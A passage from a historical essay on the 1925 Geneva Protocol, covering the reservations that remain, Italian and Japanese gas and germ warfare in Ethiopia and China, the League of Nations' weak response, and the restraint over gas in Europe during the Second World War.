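The Ford administration broke the deadlock in 1974, with the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency mediating between the committee and the Pentagon. The committee agreed not to contest the government's reading of the Protocol. In return, the government agreed to renounce the first use of herbicides and tear gas in war as national policy, with listed exceptions. Troops could still use herbicides to clear vegetation on American bases and around their immediate perimeters. They could also use tear gas defensively to save lives, for example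 when controlling rioting prisoners, rescuing a downed pilot or facing an enemy that was using civilians as a screen.

Senators asked the agency's director, Fred Iklé, what would legally prevent a later president from widening these exceptions. He answered that nothing would, but that the policy was "inextricably" linked to the Senate's consent and that changing it would have grave political consequences. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on 16 December 1974. The United States, the largest power still outside the Protocol, deposited its ratification on 10 April 1975, nearly fifty years after signing it. The compromise made this possible by leaving the meaning of "other gases" unresolved.

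### How many reservations remain

No single list gives the total number of reservations. The American list, whose latest entry is from November 1991, marks 38 states as having reservations. Of these, 31 had both French clauses, three had the retaliation clause alone, and three (the Netherlands, Suriname and the United States) reserved only the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. The last, Syria, stated only that joining did not imply recognition of Israel. A few other Arab states combined that statement with a military reservation.

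NTI's inventory of April 2008 lists 21 states that still held reservations. Eight of them, including Israel, North Korea and Vietnam, are either missing from the American list or unmarked on it. Ireland had also made reservations in 1930, but withdrew them with effect from 10 February 1972, two months before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. Including Ireland, these records show that at least 47 states, some of which no longer exist, made or inherited a reservation. By 2008, 26 of them were no longer listed as holding one.

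Some of those 26 may not have filed formal withdrawals. Several, such as Botswana and Singapore, are former British territories that inherited Britain's reservation at independence, and compilers may have treated such cases differently. Still, Zanders finds that most reserving parties have withdrawn their reservations to avoid contradicting the later conventions.

States have withdrawn their reservations slowly in the periods for which France, the depositary, has reported figures. The United Nations recorded three withdrawals between the General Assembly's 2002 resolution and the summer of 2004. The secretary-general's note *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2016) reported none since the Assembly's 2014 resolution.

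The UN General Assembly now returns to the subject every two years. *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a resolution adopted on 2 December 2024 by 181 votes to none with two abstentions, calls on states that still have reservations to withdraw them. It also repeats the 1966 appeal to observe the Protocol's "principles and objectives" and asks for a progress report at the session that opened in September 2026. According to the United Nations, the two states that abstained at the committee stage were Israel and the United States, both of which were on the 2008 list of reservation holders.

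### Whether customary law makes them moot

Many lawyers would say that the surviving reservations no longer matter, because a reservation to a treaty does not change what a state owes under customary law. If customary law forbids chemical and biological warfare, an enemy's violation may suspend the Protocol between the two countries, but the customary ban remains. The victim may retaliate only as far as the customary law on reprisals allows. Boserup made this case in 1973 and concluded that custom had made the retaliation clause largely obsolete. He regarded even reprisals in kind as legally very doubtful.

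He therefore called part of the reservation that Nixon sent to the Senate "entirely pointless". The American government already accepted a customary ban with the same scope as its own reading of the Protocol, so he could not see what it would gain from a right to suspend the treaty.

The argument depends on what the customary rule forbids, and the evidence on that is weaker. NTI's history firmly supports only the claim that "the constraints on first use" have become custom. If custom forbids only first use, it leaves states the same right to retaliate as the treaty with reservations does. Custom also depends on state practice. Mongolia, Nigeria, Israel, Kuwait and Libya all claimed the right to retaliate when they joined between 1968 and 1971, and the United States did so for chemical weapons in 1975. Boserup dismissed the recent reservations as legally meaningless, but they could equally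 be evidence that a sizeable group of governments had not accepted an absolute ban.

Customary law also does not settle the disagreement over tear gas, since a state that reads the Protocol narrowly is likely to read the customary rule the same way. Boserup thought that the solidarity of allies survived in some form, so an alliance might still claim a collective right of reprisal within whatever limits custom sets.

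For most countries, the later conventions rule out retaliation more firmly than customary law does. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has promised never to use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, and an old reservation to the Geneva Protocol does not change that. The reservations on gas therefore matter most for the few states outside the convention. Two of those states were on the 2008 list: Israel, which signed the convention but has not ratified it, and North Korea, which never signed.

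## How the ban failed in Ethiopia and China

States' reservations to the Protocol did not cause its two largest failures. Italy and Ethiopia had both accepted the ban without conditions before Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas on Ethiopian troops in December 1935. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China from July 1937 and later spread plague there. Ethiopia and China both took their evidence to the League of Nations.

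### Italy's preparations

As early as 1926, Italian planners had included gas in a scheme for invading Ethiopia. When Benito Mussolini decided to invade in December 1934, he asked for absolute superiority in artillery and gas in his directive. The historian Christian Carnevale traces the preparations through Italian, French and League archives in *Proteste inascoltate* (2023). Engineers tested aircraft sprayers in January 1935 and two months later chose the C.500.T, a bomb that held 212 kilograms of mustard gas and burst 250 metres above the ground. Mustard gas is an oily liquid that blisters the skin and damages the eyes and lungs. In May the chiefs of staff confirmed that the air force would use the gas to terrify the Ethiopians. Over the summer the army opened chemical warfare offices in its colonies of Eritrea and Somalia, on either side of Ethiopia, and stored 100,000 gas masks for its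 own troops.

Foreign governments knew a good deal about Italy's preparations. The American military attaché reported on the gas bombs in March 1935, and by August British and French diplomats had heard of gas trials in Eritrea. But none of these preparations broke the Protocol, so nobody could accuse Italy of a violation until it used gas in the war.

On 8 May 1935 the Italian ambassador in Paris protested that six ships had landed gas for Ethiopia at Djibouti. The claim was false, since Ethiopia had no chemical weapons, but Italian pressure stopped French arms from reaching the country. The Ethiopian government ordered 3,000 gas masks from Japan. They never arrived, because the envoy who bought them returned to Djibouti only after the war had ended.

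Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, hoped to deter Italian gas attacks by having the press report them as soon as war broke out, whether or not any had happened. The United Press agency and *The Times* published such reports in October 1935, and they were wrong. The reports did not deter Italy and may have made the accurate ones in December easier to doubt.

### The first attacks and their scale

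Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. On 27 October, Mussolini authorised General Rodolfo Graziani, who commanded the southern front, to use gas, but the attacks began only in December, when an Ethiopian counter-offensive threatened Italian supply lines in the north. On 22 and 23 December, Italian aircraft acting on Marshal Pietro Badoglio's orders dropped 42 C.500.T bombs, containing almost nine tonnes of mustard gas, along the Takkaze river. Badoglio acted before Mussolini gave him permission on 28 December. Graziani began using gas on 24 December.

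Mustard gas was especially effective against Ethiopian troops because they wore light clothing and went barefoot or in sandals. The heaviest bombardment began on 10 February 1936 at Amba Aradam, a mountain that blocked the Italian advance. Over five days, aircraft dropped more than 100 tonnes of mustard gas on it, and artillery fired shells filled with an arsenic compound. Mussolini also authorised Badoglio to use bacteriological weapons. Badoglio objected that nobody could predict the consequences, and Italy did not use them.

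Estimates of how much gas Italy used vary. A secret report by the Italian air staff in 1953 counted 1,020 C.500.T bombs on the northern front, enough for about 216 tonnes of mustard gas. It also counted 538 smaller bombs in the south, half of them filled with phosgene, a gas that attacks the lungs. According to Carnevale, later research has raised the total to at least 350 tonnes. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) cites an American intelligence bulletin of 1941 that gave 4,336 mustard bombs, more than three times the Italian figure. The bulletin may have included bomb types that the air staff left out.

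The casualty figures are even less certain. A Soviet estimate attributes 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to chemical weapons, while Emperor Haile Selassie told the League that mustard gas had killed tens of thousands of people. Grip and Hart doubt anyone will ever establish reliable numbers, because both sides exaggerated so much at the time.

Historians also disagree about how much the gas mattered. Carnevale concludes that it was not decisive and only spread terror. Grip and Hart think it helped turn the fighting in Italy's favour by protecting the flanks of advancing columns, disrupting Ethiopian movements and breaking morale. In January 1936 the British Foreign Office thought Italy could not win before the rainy season unless it killed the emperor or used gas on a massive scale. Italy had tanks and controlled the air, so it would probably have won eventually without gas, but perhaps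 not by May.

### From denial to a claim of reprisal

Mussolini kept news of the gas out of Italy. Abroad, his diplomats tried to divert attention from it. They sent the League medical reports and photographs of mutilated Italian prisoners, and accused the Ethiopians of firing expanding "dum-dum" bullets, which an 1899 Hague declaration had banned. Some of these complaints were true, and Grip and Hart state that both armies committed atrocities. But the Italian file also contained fabrications. Italy prepared a memorandum to show that a British firm had supplied the bullets, but its documents turned out to be forgeries by a swindler with contacts at the Italian embassy in London.

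In April 1936 Italy changed its position. Mussolini told his delegate at Geneva, Pompeo Aloisi, to defend the use of gas as retaliation for Ethiopian atrocities and to say that the gas put men out of action for only a few hours. On 20 April Aloisi came close to admitting the attacks when he told the League's Council that no convention forbade a state to use gas as a reprisal.

The law of reprisals gave Italy's claim of retaliation some basis, but Mussolini's orders show that retaliation was not his reason for using gas. *Force versus law* (1998), a study of the Red Cross in this war, lists the justifications he gave his generals. On 27 October he allowed gas as a last resort to overcome resistance, and on 16 December he allowed it for supreme reasons of defence. He first mentioned the enemy's methods of war on 28 December, almost a week after the attacks on the Takkaze. The Italian government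 did not officially acknowledge using gas in Ethiopia until 1996.

### Ethiopia's complaints to the League

Haile Selassie telegraphed the League's secretary-general, Joseph Avenol, on 30 December 1935, a week after the first gas attack. Two days later he reported the use of gas on the southern front, and on 3 January 1936 his government asked for an impartial inquiry. The complaints made Mussolini worry about foreign opinion, and he told Badoglio to avoid further gas attacks, but by 9 January he was again allowing them if necessary. Graziani used 1,700 kilograms of gas in a battle that began on 12 January.

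When the Council met on 20 January, it ignored the request and left any investigation to the Red Cross. In March, after gas fell on the town of Quoram, Ethiopia appealed again, this time directly to the Protocol's signatories. The United States, whose delegation had proposed the treaty in 1925, answered that it had never ratified the treaty. Britain had ratified it, and Anthony Eden, by then foreign secretary, told Parliament that Ethiopia had addressed its protest to Britain as well as to the League (Hansard, 1936).

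Ethiopia's next memorandum, of 21 March, went to the Committee of Thirteen, made up of every Council member except Italy. Its chairman, Salvador de Madariaga of Spain, wrote to Rome for information, but the committee sent no one to Ethiopia. Eden told Parliament on 6 April that the complaints had been referred to the Italian government, according to Hansard. Italy replied by asking why the committee had not looked into the dum-dum bullets, and one of its delegates denied that the League had any power to investigate breaches of the laws of war.

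The bombing of Harar, which Ethiopia had declared an open city, angered the British public at the end of March and persuaded the Cabinet to press harder. Eden also wanted to discourage the dictatorships from using gas in a future European war. On 8 April he asked the committee to investigate Italian conduct alone. The French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, insisted that any inquiry cover both sides, even though Eden had told him that a government's deliberate act was very different from the crimes of undisciplined soldiers.

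The committee then asked a group of jurists to study the allegations. According to *Geneva Committee*, a press report of 9 April, the British delegation gave the League's secretariat full details of its evidence. Carnevale regards that evidence as conclusive. The French again opposed accusing Italy, and the committee only appealed to both Italy and Ethiopia to respect the laws of war. Ethiopia protested that this put the victim on the same level as the invader.

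A few days later Ethiopia supplied a list of 13 places and dates, from the Takkaze on 22 December to Quoram on 4–7 April. At the Council meeting on 20 April, only Portugal and Australia supported Eden's condemnation of the gas attacks. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa, the capital, on 5 May, four months after Ethiopia first asked for an inquiry. On 8 June Mussolini authorised the use of gas against the Ethiopians who were still resisting.

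### Why the Red Cross kept silent

The International Committee of the Red Cross had better information than the League. Its delegates Sydney Brown and Marcel Junod were in Ethiopia, and foreign doctors at the field hospitals were treating mustard gas burns. One of these doctors, a Pole named Maximilian Belau, said that Italian soldiers had tortured him into signing a statement denying that Italian aircraft had bombed an American hospital. He withdrew the statement when he reached Europe and, on 23 March, described the gas attacks to two members of the committee in Geneva.

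The League asked the Red Cross for its evidence on 8 April, and the Red Cross refused the next day. Carnevale reports that the Red Cross cited its duty of neutrality. The press report *Peace Hopes* says more specifically that it refused because it was conducting its own inquiry into some of the same facts and could not hand documents to another inquiry. But *Force versus law* explains that the Red Cross had proposed its inquiry to deal with each side's claims that the other had misused the red cross emblem, not to investigate the use of gas.

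The League Council had said in January that any investigation belonged to the Red Cross, but in April the Red Cross would not help with the League's investigation. Neither the Council's statement nor the Red Cross's refusal broke a rule.

The committee had practical reasons for caution, since it needed Italy's consent to work near the front. In a passage reprinted in the ICRC's *The cross in the crosshairs*, Brown reported that the Italians had destroyed or tried to destroy almost every field hospital in Ethiopia. Personal ties probably mattered too. Max Huber, the committee's president, was a friend of Aloisi and had visited Mussolini in Rome at the end of March. Étienne Clouzot, the head of its secretariat, had accepted an Italian decoration the previous November, and he still doubted that Italy was using gas even though he saw all the reports from the field.

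At a meeting on 3 July, one of the two members who had heard Belau asked how the committee could reconcile its duty of silence with the voice of conscience. Huber answered that the committee had kept silent because it did not know the truth. This is hard to accept, given what his delegates and Belau had told the committee. The committee later changed its policy, and when its staff gathered evidence of gas attacks in Yemen in 1967, it publicly condemned the attacks twice.

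### Sanctions for the invasion alone

The League imposed economic sanctions on Italy for starting the war. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, treated a member that went to war in breach of its promises as having attacked all the others. The Council's report on the dispute (League of Nations, 1935) is dated 7 October 1935, eleven weeks before the first gas attack. The League did not add a separate penalty when Italy began using gas.

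The League's response was half-hearted even to the invasion. Britain and France, its leading powers, wanted Mussolini's help against Germany. They also hoped to negotiate a compromise peace, which would have been harder if the League had formally found Italy guilty of using gas. Britain decided in mid-June 1936 to end the sanctions. On 30 June, Haile Selassie addressed the League's Assembly over the whistles of Italian journalists and described groups of aircraft spraying soldiers, women, children, cattle and rivers. He said he had come in person because his delegates' appeals had achieved nothing.

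### Japan moves from irritants to lethal agents

Japan began making tear gas and mustard gas in 1929 at a plant on Okunoshima, a small island near Hiroshima. Historian Walter Grunden's *No Retaliation in Kind* (2017) puts the plant's peak output at 200 tons of mustard gas a month. The plant also made lewisite, an arsenic-based blister agent that acts faster than mustard gas, and a sneezing agent that the army called Red. The first reported gas attack in China took place on 18 July 1937, eleven days after full-scale war began.

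Many Japanese field commanders disliked gas at first. Wakabayashi's *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* says they considered it demeaning and feared that their troops would come to depend on it. Early attacks were mostly tests, or practice for an expected war with the Soviet Union. By the spring of 1938, Chinese resistance was so strong that Japanese units were using gas routinely.

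Japanese forces in China relied mainly on irritants. Smoke from Red candles made soldiers without masks sneeze, vomit and run, and the attackers could then bayonet or shoot them. General Hata Shunroku, who had commanded Japanese armies in China, told American interrogators in 1946 that troops needed no special permission to use tear gas or sneezing gas. Irritants could also kill by themselves. A Japanese training document of 1939 described Chinese soldiers who suffocated because they had pressed their faces into the ground to escape the smoke.

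The date when Japan began using lethal agents is less clear. An American wartime summary found no proof of their use before the autumn of 1939. But in July 1938 a British doctor, H. Talbot, examined 19 Chinese soldiers from the fighting at Matang, on the Yangtze river, and diagnosed mustard gas poisoning. One had lost both eyes, and Talbot expected five to die. An American chemical warfare officer who read his report thought that the agent was lewisite and that Japan was running a small field test with the Chinese as "test animals".

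On 13 May 1939 the Japanese high command ordered its forces to use "special material yellow" in occupied territory and to study its value in operations. Yellow was the code name for mustard gas or lewisite. Researchers found the order much later, and it removes most of the doubt about intent. Wakabayashi treats it as proof that the high command directed the use of lethal gas.

The best-documented battle took place at Ichang in October 1941, when Chinese troops were close to recapturing the city. The Japanese dropped some 300 gas bombs and fired more than 1,000 gas shells. A Chinese military spokesman announced 1,350 gas casualties, including 750 deaths, but an American officer who later investigated confirmed 1,600, including 600 deaths. The Japanese historians Awaya Kentarō and Yoshimi Yoshiaki believe that only the gas saved the Japanese garrison from defeat.

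### How China counted the attacks

China's Nationalist government listed 1,312 gas attacks and 36,968 casualties in its 1946 figures, almost all from battles involving its regular army. In 1991 Chi Hsueh-jen, writing for the Chinese army's anti-chemical warfare research division, added evidence from military telegrams and Japanese prisoners of war. He also included attacks on Communist guerrillas, which the earlier count had mostly missed. The table is based on Wakabayashi's summary in *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, with averages calculated by simple division.

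| Count | Attacks | Casualties | Casualties per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946, mainly regular troops | 1,312 | 36,968 | 28.2 |
| 1991, regular troops | 1,668 | about 47,000 | 28.2 |
| 1991, guerrillas and civilians with them | 423 | about 33,000 | 78.0 |
| 1991, total | 2,091 | about 80,000 | 38.3 |

The average number of casualties per attack among regular troops is the same in both counts to one decimal place. Chi may therefore have multiplied the old average by the number of attacks on his longer list, without finding new casualty records for each attack. If so, his count of attacks is better evidence than his casualty total.

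Chi could identify the gas in 671 cases, and in 125 of these it was mustard gas or another lethal agent. He put deaths among regular troops at about 6,000. China had a political interest in high figures because it was pressing Japan to remove some two million gas shells and canisters left in China. Still, Awaya found that Chi's account agreed with Japanese army documents on many points.

### Plague and the problem of proof

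Japan also waged biological warfare in China, mainly through Unit 731, an army unit in Manchuria led by the physician Ishii Shirō, and related units elsewhere. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Japan*, aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas over the cities of Ningbo and Changde, and troops put cholera and typhoid cultures into wells and ponds.

Nobody knows how many people died. The federation estimates tens of thousands, perhaps 200,000. In 2002, China's official news agency gave a figure of at least 270,000, according to Shoham (2015) in *China's Biological Warfare Programme*. During the war, China reported hundreds of deaths in its complaints about plague attacks on particular cities. The higher estimates cover many more places and years, and presumably include people who died as the diseases spread.

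In 1925 the Polish delegate at Geneva warned that a state could prepare germ weapons in complete secrecy. Their use in China also proved easy to deny. Plague already occurred in parts of the country, and Ishii tried to make the outbreaks look natural. When China reported the attacks to its allies in 1942, British and American experts did not believe the reports. In 1971, SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons* still titled its appendix on the subject "Alleged Japanese biological warfare in China".

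### China's complaints

China first complained to the League about gas in October 1937. Japan had left the League in 1933 after the dispute over its conquest of Manchuria, so the Council had even less influence over it than over Italy. In May 1938, after a three-hour secret session, the Council agreed to warn Japan against using gas, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Poison Gas* (1938). At the same session it also tried to keep Chile from leaving the League over the duty to impose sanctions.

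Later that year, China submitted Japanese orders that its troops had taken from the bodies of officers near Anking. One assigned chemical units to an attacking force. Another, marked for burning after use, set out how many gas cylinders each section should carry, which winds would suit an attack, and how to use leftover chlorine in clearing the city. A Chinese official sent copies to the American attaché Joseph Stilwell, who doubted that Japan had used chlorine but was satisfied that it had often used tear and sneezing gas. The League took no action beyond its warnings.

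American intelligence collected this and other evidence in a file dated 15 November 1941. In it, Brigadier General Sherman Miles concluded that Japan would use gas whenever that seemed necessary or profitable. The president was first on the distribution list. Wakabayashi finds the lack of concern for China in the file remarkable and cannot fully explain it, since American officials were condemning other Japanese atrocities at the time.

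### Roosevelt's warning

The United States became China's ally after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and it made the threat of retaliation that China could not make itself. In *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, Franklin Roosevelt warned that if Japan continued to use gas against China or any other ally, the United States would treat this as an attack on itself and answer with "retaliation in kind and in full measure".

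When Roosevelt made the threat, the United States did not have enough chemical weapons in the Pacific to carry it out on a large scale. The attacks in China continued, and Grunden finds that Japan used more blistering and vomiting agents there in 1942 and 1943. The United States never retaliated. The historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon observes in *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* that American conduct was sometimes at odds with declared policy. In late 1943, when the head of the army's Chemical Warfare Service proposed using gas against Japanese island garrisons, Roosevelt and the chiefs of staff feared that this would give Germany an excuse to use gas in Europe.

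There is better evidence that American power protected American troops. Grunden describes only a few Japanese gas attacks in the Pacific, including two with toxic smoke on Guadalcanal in January 1943. Roosevelt repeated his warning that year, this time to all the Axis powers. In the summer of 1944 the Japanese army recalled gas munitions from forward units so that desperate soldiers would not use them and provoke a massive response. In September the Okunoshima plant switched to making ordinary explosives.

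Tōjō Hideki, Japan's wartime prime minister, said after the war that Roosevelt's statement had strengthened his opposition to gas. But he was about to go on trial, and he also said he had feared American industry from the beginning. The fighting had also changed. Japan had used gas mostly while attacking in open country, but in the Pacific it was increasingly defending small islands. Grunden nevertheless concludes that fear of retaliation was the main reason for the contrast with China, and that legal prohibitions came second.

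### Why the Tokyo tribunal left gas and germs out

The Allies tried Japan's wartime leaders in Tokyo from 1946 to 1948, and China expected the charges to include chemical and biological warfare. Colonel Thomas Morrow, an American prosecutor, travelled to China in March 1946 and came back with statements from witnesses willing to testify, medical evidence and records of shells recovered from battlefields. By mid-May he had written a brief that charged Japan with using gas illegally. Within two weeks, the prosecution had cut nearly all of this evidence. According to Wakabayashi, Morrow presented material on China in court for two days in August and was then suddenly sent home without explanation, after which the subject disappeared from the trial.

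Officers of the American Chemical Warfare Service and military intelligence had influenced the cuts. They were questioning Japanese officers to learn what their own forces could use, and convictions for gas warfare would have been awkward for the Chemical Warfare Service, which wanted to keep developing gas. The prosecutors also worried that defence lawyers might repeat in court the points Tōjō had made under interrogation. When asked whether international law had forbidden the irritants he admitted approving, he answered that police everywhere used tear gas, and asked about the atom bomb. The revised brief also argued that gas had caused only a small share of Chinese casualties.

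The plague cases were harder to prove. David Sutton, another American prosecutor, interviewed doctors who had studied the outbreaks, but none of them had seen the aircraft. He judged the evidence insufficient. Better evidence existed in Tokyo, where American officers were already questioning Ishii and his staff. The United States later gave the leaders of Unit 731 immunity in exchange for their data. As the Cold War began, it wanted that information for itself and wanted Japan as an ally.

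This omission had lasting effects. Wakabayashi, writing in the early 1990s, found that Japanese governments denied guilt for any wartime crimes the Allies had not charged, and so refused to admit the gas attacks. After recovering his throne, Haile Selassie took Ethiopia's case to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, but Britain obstructed it and kept it from being seriously discussed.

### What a stronger text could have changed

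Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. They could only complain, and no organisation had a duty to investigate. A clause requiring an investigation would have made the greatest difference here. Inspectors who reached northern Ethiopia in January 1936 would have found burned patients and foreign doctors ready to testify. Flandin could not have delayed an inquiry by arguing over whom it should cover, and Italy would have had to defend its use of gas as a reprisal to people who had seen the victims.

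In the League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932), a League committee had already examined how to supervise a ban. Yet, according to Zanders, the Protocol became the legal basis for a United Nations investigation mechanism only in 1987.

Clearer wording would have helped less, because Italy and Japan made their legal arguments after deciding to use gas. A definition that explicitly covered irritants would have weakened the Japanese generals' excuse that treaties did not cover "special smoke", and a promise never to use gas, even in reprisal, would have ruled out Italy's justification. A ban on stockpiles might have given other states grounds to protest in the spring of 1935, when news of Italy's bombs leaked out. It would have done little about Japan's gas factory on Okunoshima unless Japan had joined, and Japan had not ratified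 even the Geneva Protocol, which let it keep its gas.

Other failures would have happened under almost any treaty text. By April 1936 the League had Britain's evidence and still would not accuse Italy, because France did not want to lose a possible ally against Germany. The prosecutors at Tokyo also had strong evidence of gas warfare and left it out of their case. An official finding would have made this inaction more embarrassing, and Mussolini's hesitation in January 1936 suggests embarrassment had some effect. But the League had already found Italy guilty of starting the war, and it lifted the sanctions once Italy had won.

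The great powers might have found it easier to accept a duty to supply protective equipment, since this would not have required them to confront anyone. Ethiopia could not get even 3,000 masks in time, and Chinese soldiers made their own by wrapping powdered charcoal in cloth. Masks would not have protected bare skin from mustard gas, but they would have worked well against the sneezing smoke that Japan used far more often.

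## Why gas stayed in store in Europe, and what the stores did to the ban

Unlike Ethiopia and China, the main European belligerents of 1939 to 1945 had gas to retaliate with, and they fought each other for almost six years without using it in battle on any significant scale. In his SIPRI history of chemical and biological weapons up to 1945, Robinson (1971) estimates that the world's belligerents had at least half a million tons of chemical weapons when the war ended.

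The SS did use gas for mass murder, killing prisoners, most of them Jews, in the gas chambers of its camps. That crime is separate from the question of why armies did not use gas against each other, though some people at the time connected the two. According to Moon's *Pressing at the Limits*, the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff in September 1944 to threaten Germany with retaliation in kind unless it stopped gassing Jews. The committee cited Roosevelt's warnings about gas attacks on civilians. Allied forces never retaliated with gas.

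### How much gas they had

The figures below come from Robinson and refer to agent, meaning the chemical without its bomb or shell. Filled weapons weighed about three times as much.

| Country | Early in the war | End of the war | Basis of the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Larger than the British or American stock in 1939 | 70,000 tons | US Army intelligence; other published figures are 62,000 and 250,000 tons |
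| Britain | Little more than 1,000 tons of mustard gas in mid-1940 | About 35,000 tons | Robinson's estimate of wartime supply, from records of post-war dumping at sea |
| United States | 642 short tons of mustard gas in June 1940 | 135,000 tons | Official historians of the army's Chemical Warfare Service |
| Soviet Union | Unknown | Unknown | Germany believed that output was at least 8,000 tons a month |

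The Soviet entry is better evidence of German fears than of Soviet production, since Robinson finds that most governments overestimated their enemies' stocks.

In 1939 no country had enough gas to start a gas war with confidence. German planners estimated that 25,000 tons of mustard gas would cover about five months of retaliation. American planners later calculated that using gas first would take four times as much ammunition as retaliating. Robinson concludes that until 1941 or 1942, stocks were large enough for first use only as a last resort.

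### When leaders considered using it

In June 1940, when Britain expected a German invasion, General Sir John Dill, the head of the British Army, proposed using gas against the landing troops. This would have been first use, which the Protocol forbade even with Britain's reservation. According to The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay*, the Director of Home Defence objected that Britain would lose "the incalculable moral advantage of keeping our pledges" and expose a crowded island to retaliation. A major general on Dill's staff wrote that some people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, sided with Dill on 30 June. The 1940 list *Distribution of Gas Weapons in the United Kingdom* shows 50 spray containers at each of five airfields, ready for aircraft to use against an invasion. Germany never invaded, so Churchill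 never had to order their use.

Churchill returned to the subject in 1944, after Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London. British officials considered gassing the launch sites, but this would have diverted aircraft from the invasion of France, and General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander, firmly opposed the idea. On 6 July Churchill asked for a wider study. In his minute, quoted in *Churchill's plans 'to drench Germany with poison gas' and anthrax* (Harris and Paxman, 2011), he warned that he might ask his commanders to "drench Germany with poison gas" within weeks or months. He wanted "sensible people" to study the idea "in cold blood", according to the longer text in *Churchill's 'N'* (2006), and the matter went to the Joint Planning Staff.

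Not long before, Churchill had wanted to cut the number of people making gas. The Inter-Services Committee on Chemical Warfare persuaded him to wait, and he agreed to look at the question again thirty days after D-Day, on 6 July, the date of his minute about drenching Germany.

Germany's best opportunity to use gas came on the Normandy beaches. General Omar Bradley, who led the American ground forces there, wrote that even a light sprinkling of persistent gas would have cost them their footing on Omaha Beach. Robinson mentions reports that German commanders received orders to use gas and that the orders were then cancelled. In the autumn of 1944, the Nazi leaders Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann pressed for the use of Germany's new nerve agents. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that Hitler hinted to his generals that gas might stop the Soviet advance. Nobody agreed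 with him, and he dropped the subject. After Allied bombers destroyed Dresden in February 1945, Goebbels demanded nerve gas attacks on the British.

The Soviet Union had good reasons to contaminate the ground in front of the German advance in 1941, and German officers expected it to. A Soviet chemical officer captured in 1942 explained that it had not done so because the army had lost its forward stores and much of its protective equipment. German retaliation would also have made the army's disorder worse.

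### Fear of retaliation

If fear of retaliation kept gas in store, states should have held back while the enemy could retaliate and become readier to use gas once the enemy could not. Germany in 1944 fits the first half of this prediction very well. The Allies controlled the air and planned to answer any German gas attack within 48 hours with two raids, each by 400 bombers carrying only gas. About 25 million Germans still had no gas mask in 1945. The army also depended on horses, and Germany lacked the rubber to make enough masks for them. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, reportedly gave this as one reason for not using gas.

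The explanation works less well for the early war, when Germany did not attack with gas even though Britain's threat to retaliate was weak at first. Germany had the advantage in any exchange of gas attacks on cities until about mid-1943. In October 1940 Cavendish-Bentinck, Stephens and colleagues (1940), writing for British intelligence, warned that Germany might use gas in a surprise invasion if it doubted that Britain could strike back immediately. Three months later Pound, Dill and Portal (1941), the heads of the three armed services, reported that Britain's defences against gas were fairly good but its preparations to retaliate were not.

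German leaders may have been deterred by Allied nerve agents that did not exist. They could not believe that the Allies had failed to discover them. Nerve agents are chemically related to some insecticides, so when American references to insecticide research disappeared, German experts reportedly took this as a sign that the United States had found nerve agents too. The references had disappeared because the Americans were keeping DDT secret.

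The second half of the prediction fits the evidence less well. By the summer of 1945 Germany had surrendered and Japan could not reach American cities. Gas looked likely to be effective against Japanese troops in caves, and the Chemical Warfare Service estimated that bombing Japan with it could cause five to ten million casualties. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, describe this as restraint without any threat of retaliation. That is somewhat overstated, because American intelligence still believed Japan had a substantial gas capability, and planners feared gas attacks on their landing forces and on civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. The United States also had only 248,000 chemical bombs in the Pacific, while planners wanted 1,139,000 for the first month.

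Price and Tannenwald have better cases in Korea and in France's wars in Indochina and Algeria, where well-equipped armies did not use lethal gas even though their enemies could not retaliate with it. But Robinson finds that whenever a state used chemical weapons on a large scale after 1918, it used them against an enemy that had poor protection or could not retaliate. An enemy's weakness therefore made gas warfare possible, as in Ethiopia and China, but not likely.

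### Armies that did not want gas

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro looks instead at how armed forces thought wars should be fought. His *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation* (1994) compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, both of which governments had also tried to restrict before the war. He predicts that officers will treat an accident as grounds for escalation when it involves a weapon they want to use, and will excuse or conceal it when they dislike the weapon. When German bombs fell on London by mistake, Britain responded by bombing German cities. The sinking of the liner *Athenia* on the first day of Britain's war helped bring on unrestricted submarine warfare.

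Isolated uses of gas and accidents with it had no such effect. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several Germans, but German commanders assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. In the summer of 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks and decided that the evidence was insufficient, even though twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship at Bari, in Italy, that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas contributed to a disaster that killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, and the Allies covered up its cause. When a German shell released gas from an Allied depot at Anzio, the Allied commander told his German counterpart, who believed him, that it was an accident.

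Legro traces this restraint to the way each army fought. German commanders relied on speed and let junior officers improvise, but gas required central planning and contaminated the ground they had to advance across. British army officers disliked gas because it was a technical weapon that brought civilian chemists into their affairs. In 1944 the British chiefs of staff did not want gas to replace the explosives and incendiaries in their bombers.

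The accidents are a weaker test than they seem, because a government that feared retaliation would also have hushed them up. The German general Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from publicising the Jasło incident, apparently because he thought publicity might start a gas war. The low priority of gas before the war is better evidence for Legro, since it shaped what armies could do later. But Dill's proposal shows that a reluctant army could change its mind when invasion threatened. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, adds practical reasons for German restraint. Many of the newest agents were not ready for delivery in 1939, conventional attacks succeeded without them, and raw materials later ran short.

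### A taboo, or leaders' personal dislike

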